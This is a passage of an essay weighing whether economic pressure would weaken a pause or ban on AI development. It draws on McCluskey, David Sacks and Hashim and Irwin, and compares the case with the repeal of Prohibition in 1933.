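Writing on Bayesian Investor, McCluskey expects the economic damage to create "medium-sized political pressures to weaken the pause". He has a financial interest in AI shares and some sympathy for a pause. He also expects significant pressure for a strong pause from voters worried about their jobs, and hard-to-predict pressure from national security officials. He doesn't guess which side would win.

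Others see the economic costs as decisive. In November 2025, David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that AI investment accounted for half of economic growth and that a reversal would risk a recession. "We can't afford to go backwards," he concluded. Half is at the high end of the estimates, and estimates that subtract imports are usually much lower. But his argument could persuade politicians even if the number is wrong, because few want to be blamed for a crash.

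Hashim and Irwin, at the other extreme, think voters want AI regulation so badly that "no amount of PAC money can overcome that". The 2026 results support them on regulation, which would cost most voters nothing they could see, but the results are little evidence about a ban that might cut share prices by a quarter.

McCluskey's middle position seems the most reasonable for a training cap. Many of the companies it hurt would still have a valuable business, and some hyperscalers might barely object. A full shutdown would be much harder to pass because it would hurt nearly every AI company and take away services that more than a billion people use. Companies would probably fight hardest over the details. In McCluskey's model, the fall in share prices depends more on how strict the rules are after a pause than on how long the pause lasts, so lobbyists might accept a longer pause in exchange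 for a promise of lighter regulation.

Economic pressure against a ban would continue after it passed. During the Depression, opponents of Prohibition argued that legal beer would bring back jobs and tax revenue, and in 1933 the United States repealed the amendment it had ratified 14 years earlier. Supporters of a long halt to AI development would have to overcome the same argument about jobs and tax revenue in every recession.
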